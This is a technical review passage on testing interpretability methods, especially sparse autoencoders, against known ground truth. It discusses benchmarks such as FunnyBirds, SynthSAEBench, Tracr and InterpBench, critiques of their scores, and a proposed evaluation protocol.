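- Contrastivity uses two other species that each share two parts with the bird, with no overlap between the pairs. An explanation of the score for either species should give more weight to the parts which that species shares.

The formula for correctness is

$$SD = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\rho_n,$$

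where $\rho_n$ is the rank correlation for image $n$. Suppose that removing the beak matters most, followed by the wings, tail, eyes and feet, and that an explanation has the same order except that it puts the wings before the beak. The rank correlation is 0.9, so this image scores 0.95. An explanation that ranked the parts at random would score about 0.5, not 0.

Hesse and colleagues tested 24 combinations of a network and an explanation method. These are some of the results:

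| Network | Explanation | Completeness | Correctness | Contrastivity | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet | its own | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| VGG16 | Grad-CAM | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| ResNet-50 | Grad-CAM | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| ViT-B/16 | Grad-CAM | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.66 |
| ViT-B/16 | Chefer LRP | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| ProtoPNet | its own | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.48 |

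Grad-CAM and Chefer LRP both produce heat maps. The Grad-CAM rows show how much a method's score depends on the network it explains. Grad-CAM scores highest on BagNet, perhaps because BagNet processes small regions separately and a heat map also presents them separately.

Correctness was the weakest point. The best of the 24 combinations scored 0.79, which corresponds to an average rank correlation of only 0.58. ProtoPNet scored 0.24, which corresponds to −0.52, so its explanations tended to give the most weight to the parts that mattered least. Hesse and colleagues examined 1,000 of the image patches that ProtoPNet matched to its prototypes. Only 510 shared a part with the prototype's own patch, and 26.3% touched no part of the bird.

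LIME, which only marks regions as important or not, has one of the lowest means, about 0.3, because the protocol counts its undefined correctness and contrastivity as zeros. Small differences between means also tell us little, because when Hesse and colleagues retrained three networks, the mean scores of two explanation methods changed by up to 0.039, and some individual checks by more than 0.1.

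The contents of each FunnyBirds image are known, but the importance of a part is measured on one trained network. Removing one part at a time also assumes that the network processes the parts separately, which Hesse and colleagues acknowledge may not be true. If the beak and the tail each identify a species, removing either one may barely change the network's output.

The renderer that Hesse and colleagues built could supply pairs of images for testing SAEs, though they did not test SAEs. A feature that represents beaks should switch off when the beak disappears and stay the same when only the tail disappears. Klotz and colleagues use a similar test, but it depends on an image generator that sometimes makes the wrong edit.

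The birds' parts always sit in their normal places. *Two4Two* (Schuessler, Weiß and Sixt, 2021) offers a simpler world for testing arrangement, with two abstract animals made of the same eight blocks. Four blocks form a spine, and two pairs of arms attach to it. One animal has one pair of arms moved inwards and the other has both pairs moved outwards, so the class depends on where the arms are along the spine. A tester can move the arms continuously without changing how they look.

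Schuessler and colleagues designed the images for experiments with people. They trained a classifier on animals whose colour and rotation also predicted the class, then showed 30 participants a grid of images sorted by the classifier's score. While 83% recognised that the classifier used arm position, only 43% noticed that it used colour and 47% that it used rotation. Researchers who interpret a feature by looking at the images that activate it most strongly could miss similar influences.

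### Collages of known objects

Fel and colleagues tested the features themselves, using images whose contents they knew. For each of 12 datasets, they made 2,000 collages, each with four objects, such as gems, drawn from a set of 9 to 20. A pretrained vision network turned each collage into a single vector, and they trained SAEs on these vectors with exactly as many features as there were objects in the set. Ideally, each object would get its own feature.

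For object $j$, the score is the accuracy of the best single feature with the best threshold,

$$\text{Accuracy}_j = \max_{i,\lambda}\; P\big[(z_i > \lambda) = y_j\big],$$

where $z_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ and $y_j$ records whether the object is in the collage. On DINOv2, TopK scored 0.814 and the archetypal SAE 0.948. The relaxed version scored 0.945, and the other three vision networks gave a similar picture.

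These accuracies have a high floor because a feature with a high enough threshold is never active, which is correct for every collage without the object. If a collage contains four different objects out of 20, all equally common, this useless feature is right 80% of the time. With nine objects, it is right 56% of the time. An average of 0.81 is therefore less impressive than it looks, and the gap between the two types of SAE is larger relative to the range above this floor. The formula also allows one feature to be the best match for two objects.

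The answer key lists objects, but nobody knows whether the vision network represents each gem with its own direction. If the network instead has directions for colour and shape, an SAE that correctly recovers them could score lower for doing so.

### Activations with 16,384 known directions

Artificial activations remove this uncertainty. The test by Song and colleagues with 16 directions in eight dimensions is an early example, but its features were few and independent. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, scaled the idea up to 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions and added several complications that they expect in real networks. Each activation is a sum

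$$a = \sum_i c_i d_i + b,$$

where $d_i$ is a known direction, $c_i$ is its strength and $b$ is a fixed offset. On average, 34 features are active at once.

To create an activation, the program draws a random number for every feature and switches on each feature whose number exceeds its threshold. The thresholds determine how common each feature is, with target rates ranging from 40% to 0.05% before the program corrects for the effects described next. The random numbers are slightly correlated, so some features tend to occur together.

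The program then applies 128 trees, which hold 10,880 features in total. Each tree has a general feature at the root and three further levels, and every feature above the bottom level has four children. A child can be active only if its parent is, and at most one child of the same parent can be active at a time. If "bird" were a root, "gull" and "pigeon" could be two of its children. "Gull" would never be active without "bird" or together with "pigeon", and it would be stronger when "bird" was stronger.

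One score measures whether an SAE has found the right directions. It is the average matched cosine that Song and colleagues used to compare runs, computed here between the learned features and the true ones. The other score measures whether the features are active at the right times. It pairs each learned feature with the true feature closest in direction, computes the F1 score between their activity, and averages over the dictionary.

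A small example shows how the scores can differ. Suppose the true directions are "beak" at $(1,0)$ and "feet" at $(0,1)$, and an SAE learns the directions $(0.8, 0.6)$ and $(0,1)$. The best matching pairs these with "beak" and "feet" at cosines of 0.8 and 1, so the direction score is 0.9.

In an example with ten activations, four contain "beak" and five contain "feet". The first learned feature is active on all four with "beak", but also on two that contain only "feet". Its precision is 4/6 and its recall is 1, so its F1 is 0.8. The second is active on three of the five activations with "feet" and on nothing else, so its precision is 1, its recall is 0.6 and its F1 is 0.75. The average F1 is 0.775. The second feature has the lower F1 despite its perfect direction, because the encoder fails to activate it on two of the activations with "feet".

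Several learned features can have the same closest true feature without lowering the average F1. The benchmark therefore also reports what fraction of the dictionary tracks different true features.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five types of SAE with 4,096 features each, a quarter of the true number, because they expect dictionaries for real language models to be too small as well. Matryoshka SAEs came closest to the true features by both scores, although they reconstructed the activations poorly. Their best F1 was about 0.88. Linear classifiers trained with labels for the 4,096 most common features reached 0.974, so the activations contained the information needed to detect those features more accurately. The comparison isn't entirely even, because the classifiers had labels and the SAEs may have learned different features.

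MP-SAE, which chooses its active features one at a time, had the best reconstruction but scored poorly on feature directions and activity. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso put the same features into fewer dimensions, so that they overlapped more, its explained variance rose but both other scores fell. MP-SAE had apparently learned to exploit accidental overlaps between directions. On a real network, the analyst would have seen only the improved reconstruction.

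The two main scores can also move in opposite directions for the same SAE. When feature strengths varied more, every type of SAE found better directions, but their F1 scores fell because a weak activation is hard to distinguish from overlap with other features.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe the benchmark as a lower bar. Every feature is built as a straight direction, as SAEs assume, so an SAE's failure can't be blamed on a network that represents things in some other way. But an SAE's success would not show that real networks resemble the benchmark's data. Nobody knows how many features a real network has or how strongly they are correlated, so the benchmark's settings for both are guesses. The benchmark also draws each activation separately, with nothing corresponding to neighbouring patches, so it cannot test whether a feature covers a whole wing.

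### A part model rewritten as a network

We can't tell what a network computes from images or activations, but a DPM's computation is known. *Deformable Part Models are Convolutional Neural Networks* shows how to write that computation exactly as a network with a fixed number of layers, one for each step of the search.

The first layer slides the root filter and the part filters over the image features, which is an ordinary convolution. It produces a map of responses for each filter. The next layer applies a distance transform to each part's map. With scores instead of costs, the transform is

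$$D_f(p) = \max_q \big[ f(q) - d(p-q) \big], \qquad d(r) = ar^2 + br,$$

where $f(q)$ is the part's response at position $q$, and $a$ and $b$ come from its spring. Standard max pooling is the special case in which $d$ is zero inside a fixed window and infinite outside it. When the strong response of the part worked through earlier lies two cells from the anchor, distance-transform pooling gives the net score of 0.7. Max pooling gives 0.9 if its window reaches two cells and 0.5 if it reaches only one.

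A "geometry filter" then combines the maps. It has one channel for the root and one for each part, and each channel is zero except for a single 1 at the part's anchor. Convolving with this filter looks up each part's pooled score at its anchor and adds it to the root's score. If the parts use a finer grid than the root, an extra layer after pooling reduces their maps to the root's grid. The last layer, called maxout, keeps the highest component score at each position.

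The method works for any part model with an exact search that takes a fixed number of steps, including models whose springs form a tree. It does not work for models that need repeated approximate searches because their springs form loops. The rewritten network starts from image features, so a test with the original detector would first compute the HOG features and pass them to the network.

### Programs turned into weights

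Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) built a similar source of test cases for transformers with Tracr, a compiler that converts short programs into a transformer's weights. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to the two main kinds of transformer layer. Some operations change the value at each position separately, as a feedforward layer does, and others select positions and average their values, as attention does.

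One of their programs computes, at each letter, the share of letters so far that are "x". For the text "xacx" the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The compiled network works with vectors of 14 numbers, 12 of which describe the input. A feedforward layer sets the thirteenth number to 1 wherever the letter is "x". An attention layer then averages these values over the text so far and writes the result into the fourteenth. Every variable has its own direction, perpendicular to all the others, so a tester knows which directions an extraction method should find and which layer writes each one.

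Compiled networks are much tidier than trained ones, since most of their weights are zero and they never store more features than they have dimensions. Lindner and colleagues tried to make them more realistic by training a matrix that compresses the vectors into fewer dimensions while the rest of the network stays fixed. The letter-counting network worked as well with six dimensions as with 14. With eight, it mostly dropped the unneeded letters and gave separate dimensions to the variables it needed.

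The same procedure worked less well on a program that sorts numbers. The compressed network sorted almost perfectly, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with those of the compiled network. The compiled network had used a separate direction for each possible target position of a number, while the compressed one seemed to store the position as a single quantity. The program therefore no longer described exactly how the network computed its results, even though those results were still almost always correct. Lindner and colleagues regard tests on compiled networks as a minimum requirement rather than full validation.

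### Networks trained to follow an algorithm

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) tried to get more natural weights while keeping the correct answer known. They trained 86 small transformers to follow known algorithms, 85 of them from compiled programs. They assigned each step of an algorithm to an attention head or feedforward layer, then checked the assignment during training by swapping values between inputs.

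Suppose the letter-counting program reads "xaa" and answers 1/3. If we replace its record of which letters are "x" with the record from "xxa", it will answer 2/3. When training replaces the output of the new network's assigned component with that component's output for "xxa", any answer other than 2/3 adds to the loss.

An earlier version of this method stopped there, but Gupta and colleagues found that components with no assigned step often still affected the answer. Their stricter version also swaps those components and penalises any change in the output. In the example, swapping an unassigned component must leave the answer at 1/3. They trained the 16 networks in their main evaluation until both kinds of swap gave the right output on every validation example.

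The resulting weights are distributed much like those of a normally trained network. Gupta and colleagues also checked the answer key with interventions not used in training. Only the assigned components mattered when they replaced a component's output with its average, but some unassigned ones also mattered when they replaced it with zeros. They note that the circuits may therefore not be entirely correct, though researchers also consider replacement with zeros unreliable.

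Researchers used these networks to compare methods that search for the components and connections behind a behaviour. ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, did clearly better than subnetwork probing, which uses gradients to learn what to keep. An earlier comparison, based largely on circuits that people had worked out by hand, found little difference between the two. However, the strict training left the networks with very small gradients, which may have put some gradient-based methods at a disadvantage.

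Gupta and colleagues did not evaluate SAEs, because each network performs a single task and has too few features for a meaningful test. The answer key also specifies only which component carries out a step, not the direction that represents the result inside that component, which is what an SAE is supposed to find.

### A proposal for testing extraction on an unrolled part model

An unrolled DPM could provide known directions, computations and responses to displacement in a single vision system. The test proposed below uses a detector for 20 kinds of object, with two components per kind and six parts per component, which gives 240 part responses at every position.

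1. Remove each part in turn and measure how the detections change on a fixed set of images. Only parts whose removal makes a difference go into the answer key.
2. Set weak responses to zero, because SAEs assume that few features are active at once and a filter responds at least a little almost everywhere. Check that the detector still works, and use this altered version from then on.
3. Hide the parts. In the unrolled network each part has its own channel, so there is nothing to extract. Multiply the 240 responses at each position by a known rotation matrix, and let the next layer undo the rotation before pooling. The output stays the same, but every part now corresponds to a direction spread over all the channels. Do the same after the pooling layer.
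4. Train SAEs on the rotated activations from independent starts, without setting the dictionary size to the true number of parts. Score the directions and the activity as SynthSAEBench does.
5. Move a part's peak response within its map and compare the extracted features with the predicted values.

Moving the peak inside the network avoids editing the photograph. The table below gives the predictions for the part with a response of 0.9 at its peak and 0.5 at its anchor. The last column is for a control network that replaces the distance transform with max pooling over two cells in each direction.

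| Displacement in cells | Before pooling, at the peak | After distance-transform pooling, at the anchor | After max pooling, at the anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A feature extracted before pooling should follow the part at full strength, while one extracted after pooling should weaken quadratically at the anchor and then level off. If a method produces the same curve for both, it has failed to detect the spring.

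A method also fails if it misses a part in the answer key or learns one feature that responds to two unrelated parts. The tester should separately count cases where several features share one part, since an oversized dictionary can cause them. A method that also looks for relations between parts should find none here, because moving two parts of a DPM lowers the score by the sum of the drops from moving each one alone. This holds only for a fixed component and root position, so the tester should read the score there instead of taking the highest score in the image.

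A harder version would compress the 240 responses into fewer than 240 dimensions. The next layer could then recover them only approximately, and the sorting network in Tracr suggests that the computation may also change. The tester would have to repeat the removals and displacements on the compressed network before using the answer key.

### What each approach fixes

| Approach | What the tester fixes | What stays unknown |
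|---|---|---|
| FunnyBirds | Which parts are in the image and where | Which directions the network uses for them |
| Two4Two | The position of the arms and any misleading cues | Whether a trained network relies on the arms or the cues |
| Collages | Which objects are in the image | Whether the network has a separate direction for each object |
| SynthSAEBench | Every direction, its strength and when it is active | Whether real activations have this structure |
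| Unrolled DPM (proposed test) | The parts' directions, the springs and the response to displacement | Whether a method that succeeds here can find parts that a network learned for itself |
| Tracr | The full program and the direction of every variable | Whether a method that works on such tidy weights works on trained ones |
| InterpBench | Which component carries out each step | Which direction inside the component holds the result |

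## How tests with known answers mislead

Suppose a dataset of rendered birds includes a species with a hooked beak and a long tail, and no other species has that tail. A network can learn to recognise the species by its tail alone. If the answer key lists both parts, a method that correctly reports that the beak has no influence will get a lower score.

### When the answer key describes the data

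Akhavan Rahnama (2023), in *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It*, calls this the blame problem. When an explanation disagrees with the key, the tester doesn't know whether to blame the explanation method or the model. The paper illustrates this with two features. A program generates 1,000 noisy data points from the formula $Y = 2x_0 - x_1$ and trains a logistic regression on them, a simple classifier that multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. There are at least four ways to work out how much each feature matters:

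| Source of the key | Resulting importance |
|---|---|
| The formula that generated the data | The same for every data point |
| The weights of the trained model | The same for every data point |
| Change in the output when a feature takes its average value | None for $x_1$ at most data points |
| Each weight multiplied by the feature's value | Different from one data point to the next |

The answer key derived from the formula would stay the same even if the classifier had learned something else. Suppose the formula is $2x_0 - x_1$, and $x_0$ and $x_1$ always have the same value in the training data, as the colours of a bird's beak and feet might. Then $2x_0 - x_1$ equals $x_0$, so a model with weights (2, −1) makes the same predictions on these data as a model with weights (1, 0). If training produces (1, 0), the correct explanation is that $x_1$ has no influence, but the answer key gives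 it a negative influence.

Akhavan Rahnama prefers to take the known answers from a model simple enough to read, where each feature's contribution is its weight multiplied by its value. With weights (2, −1), the data point (1, 3) gets contributions of 2 and −3, while (3, 1) gets 6 and −1. A DPM can be read in the same way because the contributions of its parts add up to the score. With either model, a method that explains the simple model correctly may still fail on a deep network.

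Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, instead measure the key on the trained model. They extend the part-removal method of FunnyBirds to silhouettes, time series and tables of numbers. To make a time series, they follow a bird's outline and record each point's distance from the centre, so removing the wings changes a particular stretch of the series. Their time-series classifier is mediocre, with an F1 of 0.63, but the key is still valid because it records what the classifier depends on, whether or not its answers are right.

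With such a key, a low score is harder to blame on the model. On silhouettes, the best of six explanation methods scored only 0.38 for similarity to the key, where 1 is a perfect match.

Artificial activations are another way to avoid the blame problem, because they are built directly from the known directions instead of coming from a trained model. But a tester who looks at the wrong score can still miss the SAE's failure.

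### High explained variance without the right features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, generated activations from 3,200 features, each a random direction in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. They gave every SAE the correct dictionary size and sparsity. In one version of the test, all the features were equally common. In the other, the most common features were up to 20,000 times as common as the rarest, which is closer to the long-tailed frequencies researchers find in practice.

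When all features were equally common, TopK SAEs recovered 99.9% of the true directions. BatchTopK SAEs found only 3 of the 3,200 with a cosine above 0.8, and JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs also recovered almost none. Yet these three types still explained about 67% of the variance. When some features were more common than others, all four types explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered only 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

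Explained variance counts each feature roughly in proportion to how often it is active. We calculate from the feature frequencies in this test that the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all activity, so an SAE can explain much of the variance while missing over 90% of the dictionary. An SAE can't do this when all features are equally common, but even a wrong dictionary can then offer a fairly good combination for most activations, because there are about $5 \times 10^{51}$ ways to choose 20 directions from 3,200.

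The true directions with their true strengths would have explained 100% of the variance, so a score of 71% in this test was a warning. On a real network, nobody knows what the right dictionary would score. Testers who know the true directions should report recovery separately for common and rare features. Otherwise, a dictionary that lacks a feature for an unusual beak may look almost complete.

Korznikov and colleagues doubt that TopK's success carries over to real networks. They found that partly random versions of TopK SAEs scored nearly as well as trained ones on the language model Gemma 2 2B, and they conclude that TopK's advantage was an artifact of the simplified test. Their evidence doesn't establish this, because the scores on Gemma don't measure recovery.

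TopK also did best in a repeat of the comparison on SynthSAEBench, whose features are correlated. With 20 active features, TopK's average best cosine was 0.64, against 0.31 to 0.44 for the other types. Matryoshka came last there, although it came closest to the true features in tests by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, who used different settings and left out TopK. The ranking of SAE types can evidently change with the training settings and the scoring rule, even when the true directions stay the same.

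### Random components that score well

When the correct answers are unknown, researchers judge SAEs by indirect scores. To measure interpretability, they have one language model describe what a feature responds to and another use that description to predict which texts activate it. Guessing would score 0.5. Sparse probing measures how well the best one or few features detect a concept, such as a profession. Causal editing swaps some feature strengths between, say, "Paris" and "Tokyo", then checks whether the model names a different country for Paris but still names the same language.

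Korznikov and colleagues tested whether good scores require learned features by training SAEs with 73,728 features on Gemma, along with three restricted versions. A frozen decoder keeps its random feature directions throughout training, and a frozen encoder keeps its random encoder weights. A soft-frozen decoder can adjust each direction as long as its cosine similarity with the random starting direction stays at 0.8 or more. The soft-frozen version scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for causal editing, while a fully trained SAE scored 0.90 and 0.72.

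However, features in the soft-frozen version can still learn to partly match true features. Each feature must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction, so it can turn by up to 37 degrees. This lets it combine 0.8 of its starting direction with 0.6 of any perpendicular direction, and so reach a cosine of 0.6 with a true feature. Unrelated directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given true direction has practically no chance of lying within any feature's permitted range, but this rules out only an exact match.

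Their results for tighter limits support this objection. The table is for BatchTopK with 160 active features, and its second column follows from the geometry.

| Required cosine with random start | Highest cosine with a perpendicular direction | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1 | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
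| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 1 (frozen) | 0 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |

Reconstruction and causal editing get worse as the limit tightens from 0.80 to 1, so the learned part of each direction contributes to both. Sparse probing shows no such trend. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that among tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by chance.

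They also say the restricted versions "match" trained SAEs, which is too strong. Across three layers in two language models, the trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, and scored significantly higher in 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing. Many of the differences are small, though, so a good score alone is weak evidence that an SAE has learned the right features.

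A test of run stability would probably expose these restricted decoders, although Korznikov and colleagues did not try it. Two frozen dictionaries with independent starts would share almost no features. If two soft-frozen features rotated as far as possible towards the same perpendicular direction, their cosine would be about 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, well below the usual threshold of 0.7. But if the frozen dictionaries had the same start, they would match perfectly.

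The evidence for vision is more limited. Korznikov and colleagues compared trained and random SAEs on CLIP by looking at the images that activated their features. Some trained features in layers 3 and 9 were clearer than the random ones, but many in layers 5 and 7 were ambiguous.

Another control is to train the SAE as usual, but on a randomised network. Korznikov and colleagues cite *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that SAEs find features even in untrained transformers. Gerasimov and colleagues later saw the same with an untrained GPT-2.

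Such features may be real. A random transformer still gives the word "beak" a different vector from the word "feet", so an SAE can find a "beak" feature that reflects the input rather than anything the network learned. Akhavan Rahnama similarly objects to tests that randomise a model because the randomised model may still extract useful information. The control therefore shows how well an SAE can score on an untrained network, and evidence of learned features has to come from the difference between the trained and untrained networks.

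### Scores that are unreliable themselves

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six scores in SAEBench, the standard collection of SAE tests for language models. Two of them measure the effect of removing features:

- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier trained on biased data, in which, for example, all the doctors are men. It removes the features most associated with gender and measures how much of the classifier's lost accuracy returns.
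- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) trains a classifier for each of several professions. It removes the features that matter most to one classifier and measures how much more that classifier suffers than the others.

Chanin first scored the same SAE five times with different evaluation seeds. If the standard deviation is $s$, two SAEs that are each scored once must differ by about

$$2.78 \times \sqrt{2} \times s \approx 3.9\,s$$

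before the difference is significant at the 5% level. The factor 2.78 allows for having estimated $s$ from only five runs.

| Score | Mean | Standard deviation as share of mean | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 113 datasets, five features | 0.800 | 0.2% | 0.008 |
| Interpretability | 0.839 | 0.5% | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, 5 datasets, one feature | 0.722 | 1.2% | 0.035 |
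| SCR, 10 features removed | 0.174 | 4.4% | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 features removed | 0.094 | 23% | 0.083 |

This noise may also explain the gap of 0.03 between single runs in Korznikov and colleagues' comparison with soft-frozen SAEs. Chanin's interpretability score averages over 1,000 features. In a smaller test with 200 features, the number Korznikov and colleagues used, the standard deviation was 0.010.

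Chanin then trained four SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens each and scored them at intervals. Reconstruction improved, but TPP fell in all four whenever the test removed 50 or more features. SCR fell in two of the four even at its standard setting of 10 features. Anyone who relied on these scores would conclude that training had made the SAEs worse.

A falling score could be right, since better reconstruction doesn't guarantee better features. To check this, Chanin built versions of sparse probing, SCR and TPP for SynthSAEBench and scored 35 SAEs whose true quality was known. Sparse probing with 16 features ranked the SAEs in roughly the right order. Its rank correlation with the direction score ranged from 0.49 to 0.87, depending on the task. The correlation was −0.03 for TPP at its standard setting. For SCR, it was 0.65 with 10 features removed but −0.64 with 500 removed.

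Chanin also scored an oracle, an artificial SAE with the true directions and exact activations for the 4,096 most common features. At SCR's standard setting, 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher than this oracle.

SCR's correlation with the direction score ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 across altered versions of the benchmark. Chanin treats this as a further failure, but each version had only five trained SAEs, and a rank correlation over so few can vary widely by chance. The oracle's low rank is stronger evidence against SCR.

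Even sparse probing can miss differences between SAEs. With 16 features, nearly every trained SAE scored above 0.99 on detecting single true features, although their direction scores ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. On Gemma, Chanin compared four similar Matryoshka SAEs, each trained with three seeds. Only 7 of 34 scores reliably distinguished them, and four of those seven were basic measures such as explained variance. Chanin recommends the 113-dataset version of sparse probing and advises against SCR and TPP.

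Another test used deliberately damaged copies of an SAE for Gemma. One copy kept the encoder but shuffled the directions among the features. A second had random weights and about the same number of active features as the original.

| Score | Intact SAE | Shuffled directions | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
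| Causal editing | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

Sparse probing and interpretability depend only on the encoder, so they can't detect that the directions are wrong. SCR and TPP do respond to the damage, but they failed the other tests. Someone who ran only one of these tests could easily pick the wrong score.

The audit's known answers come from SynthSAEBench, which Chanin helped to create, so its rank correlations depend on how realistic that benchmark is. The audit also can't test interpretability or causal editing, because artificial directions have no meaning in words.

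### When the test shares the method's assumptions

In their test on tables, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues used three features that each ran from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. The importance of a feature was the change in the network's output when that feature dropped by one step:

$$g_j = f(x) - f(x - 0.01\,e_j) \approx 0.01\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j},$$

where $e_j$ is 1 for feature $j$ and 0 for the others. The right-hand side is the gradient, which is also what one of the explanation methods computes. That method scored 0.98 for similarity, against 0.78 for the next best. The researchers attribute the generally higher scores on tables to the simpler task, but the gradient method's lead probably comes from the way they defined the key. On silhouettes, where the key records the removal of whole parts, the same method scored 0.38.

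A test can also penalise a sound method by defining the correct answer as something other than what the method measures. Integrated gradients, which scored 0.64 on the tables, explains the difference between an input and a baseline of zeros. For the function $\sin(\pi x/2)$ at $x = 1$, moving $x$ back one step changes the output by 0.0001, while moving it back to zero changes the output by 1.

Other tests with shared assumptions include Spatial-SAE's smooth artificial images, compiled networks with their perpendicular variables, and SynthSAEBench with its straight feature directions.

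Chanin and Garriga-Alonso defend the realism of SynthSAEBench by pointing out that it reproduces five patterns known from language models:

- Matryoshka SAEs have good features despite poor reconstruction.
- MP-SAEs have good reconstruction but poor features.
- Ordinary classifiers detect concepts better than SAE features do.
- Allowing more active features raises recall and lowers precision.
- BatchTopK and JumpReLU perform about equally well.

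They conclude that performance on the benchmark transfers to real language models, but some of these patterns are weak evidence for that. Almost any test would show the trade-off between precision and recall, because a feature that is active more often catches more true cases but also raises more false alarms. A classifier trained with labels will also usually beat a feature learned without them.

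The results for Matryoshka and MP-SAEs are more informative, since an unrealistic benchmark could easily have ranked them differently. But the rerun by Korznikov and colleagues shows that the Matryoshka result depends on the settings. The language-model side of the comparison also relies partly on SAEBench, which has problems that Chanin later documented. And researchers already knew all five patterns, so the benchmark has not yet predicted anything that a later language-model experiment confirmed.

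The patterns are in averages over thousands of features. They give some support for using the benchmark to compare types of SAE, but they are not evidence that a particular beak feature is real.

The benchmark is a lower bar, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call it, only if it is easier than a real network in every respect, and nobody knows whether it is. They estimate that the benchmark's directions overlap about as much as a billion features would in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B. If Gemma has far fewer than a billion features, its directions may overlap less, and an SAE that fails the benchmark might still work on Gemma.

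### A short protocol

These checks apply to any test with a known answer, including the proposed test on an unrolled part model.

1. Score an oracle that has the true directions and the true activations. If a trained SAE beats it, as happened with SCR, don't use that score.
2. Score a degraded control, such as a trained SAE with its directions shuffled among its features. If the score stays the same, it can't support any claim about directions, though it may still be useful for judging when features are active.
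3. Score a random control with the same dictionary size and sparsity. If $s$ is the SAE's score, $r$ the random control's and $o$ the oracle's, report $(s - r)/(o - r)$ as well as $s$. Chanin's interpretability score of 0.790 looks high, but with a random score of 0.694 and a maximum of 1, it covers only 31% of the available range. Add an SAE with a frozen decoder, and if the claim is that a network has learned something, an SAE trained on an untrained copy of that network.
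4. Change an assumption that the method shares with the test, and keep the scoring rule the same. For a method that expects neighbouring patches to be similar, shuffle the patches. For an ordinary SAE, make some features much rarer than others, or let a part's direction change gradually with its pose.
5. Check the method on a trained network, with predictions written down in advance. For a beak feature in a FunnyBirds classifier, run the part-removal test with the renderer, then ablate the feature. The species score should fall mainly in images where removing the beak also lowers it. Repeat the check with an SAE from an independent start.
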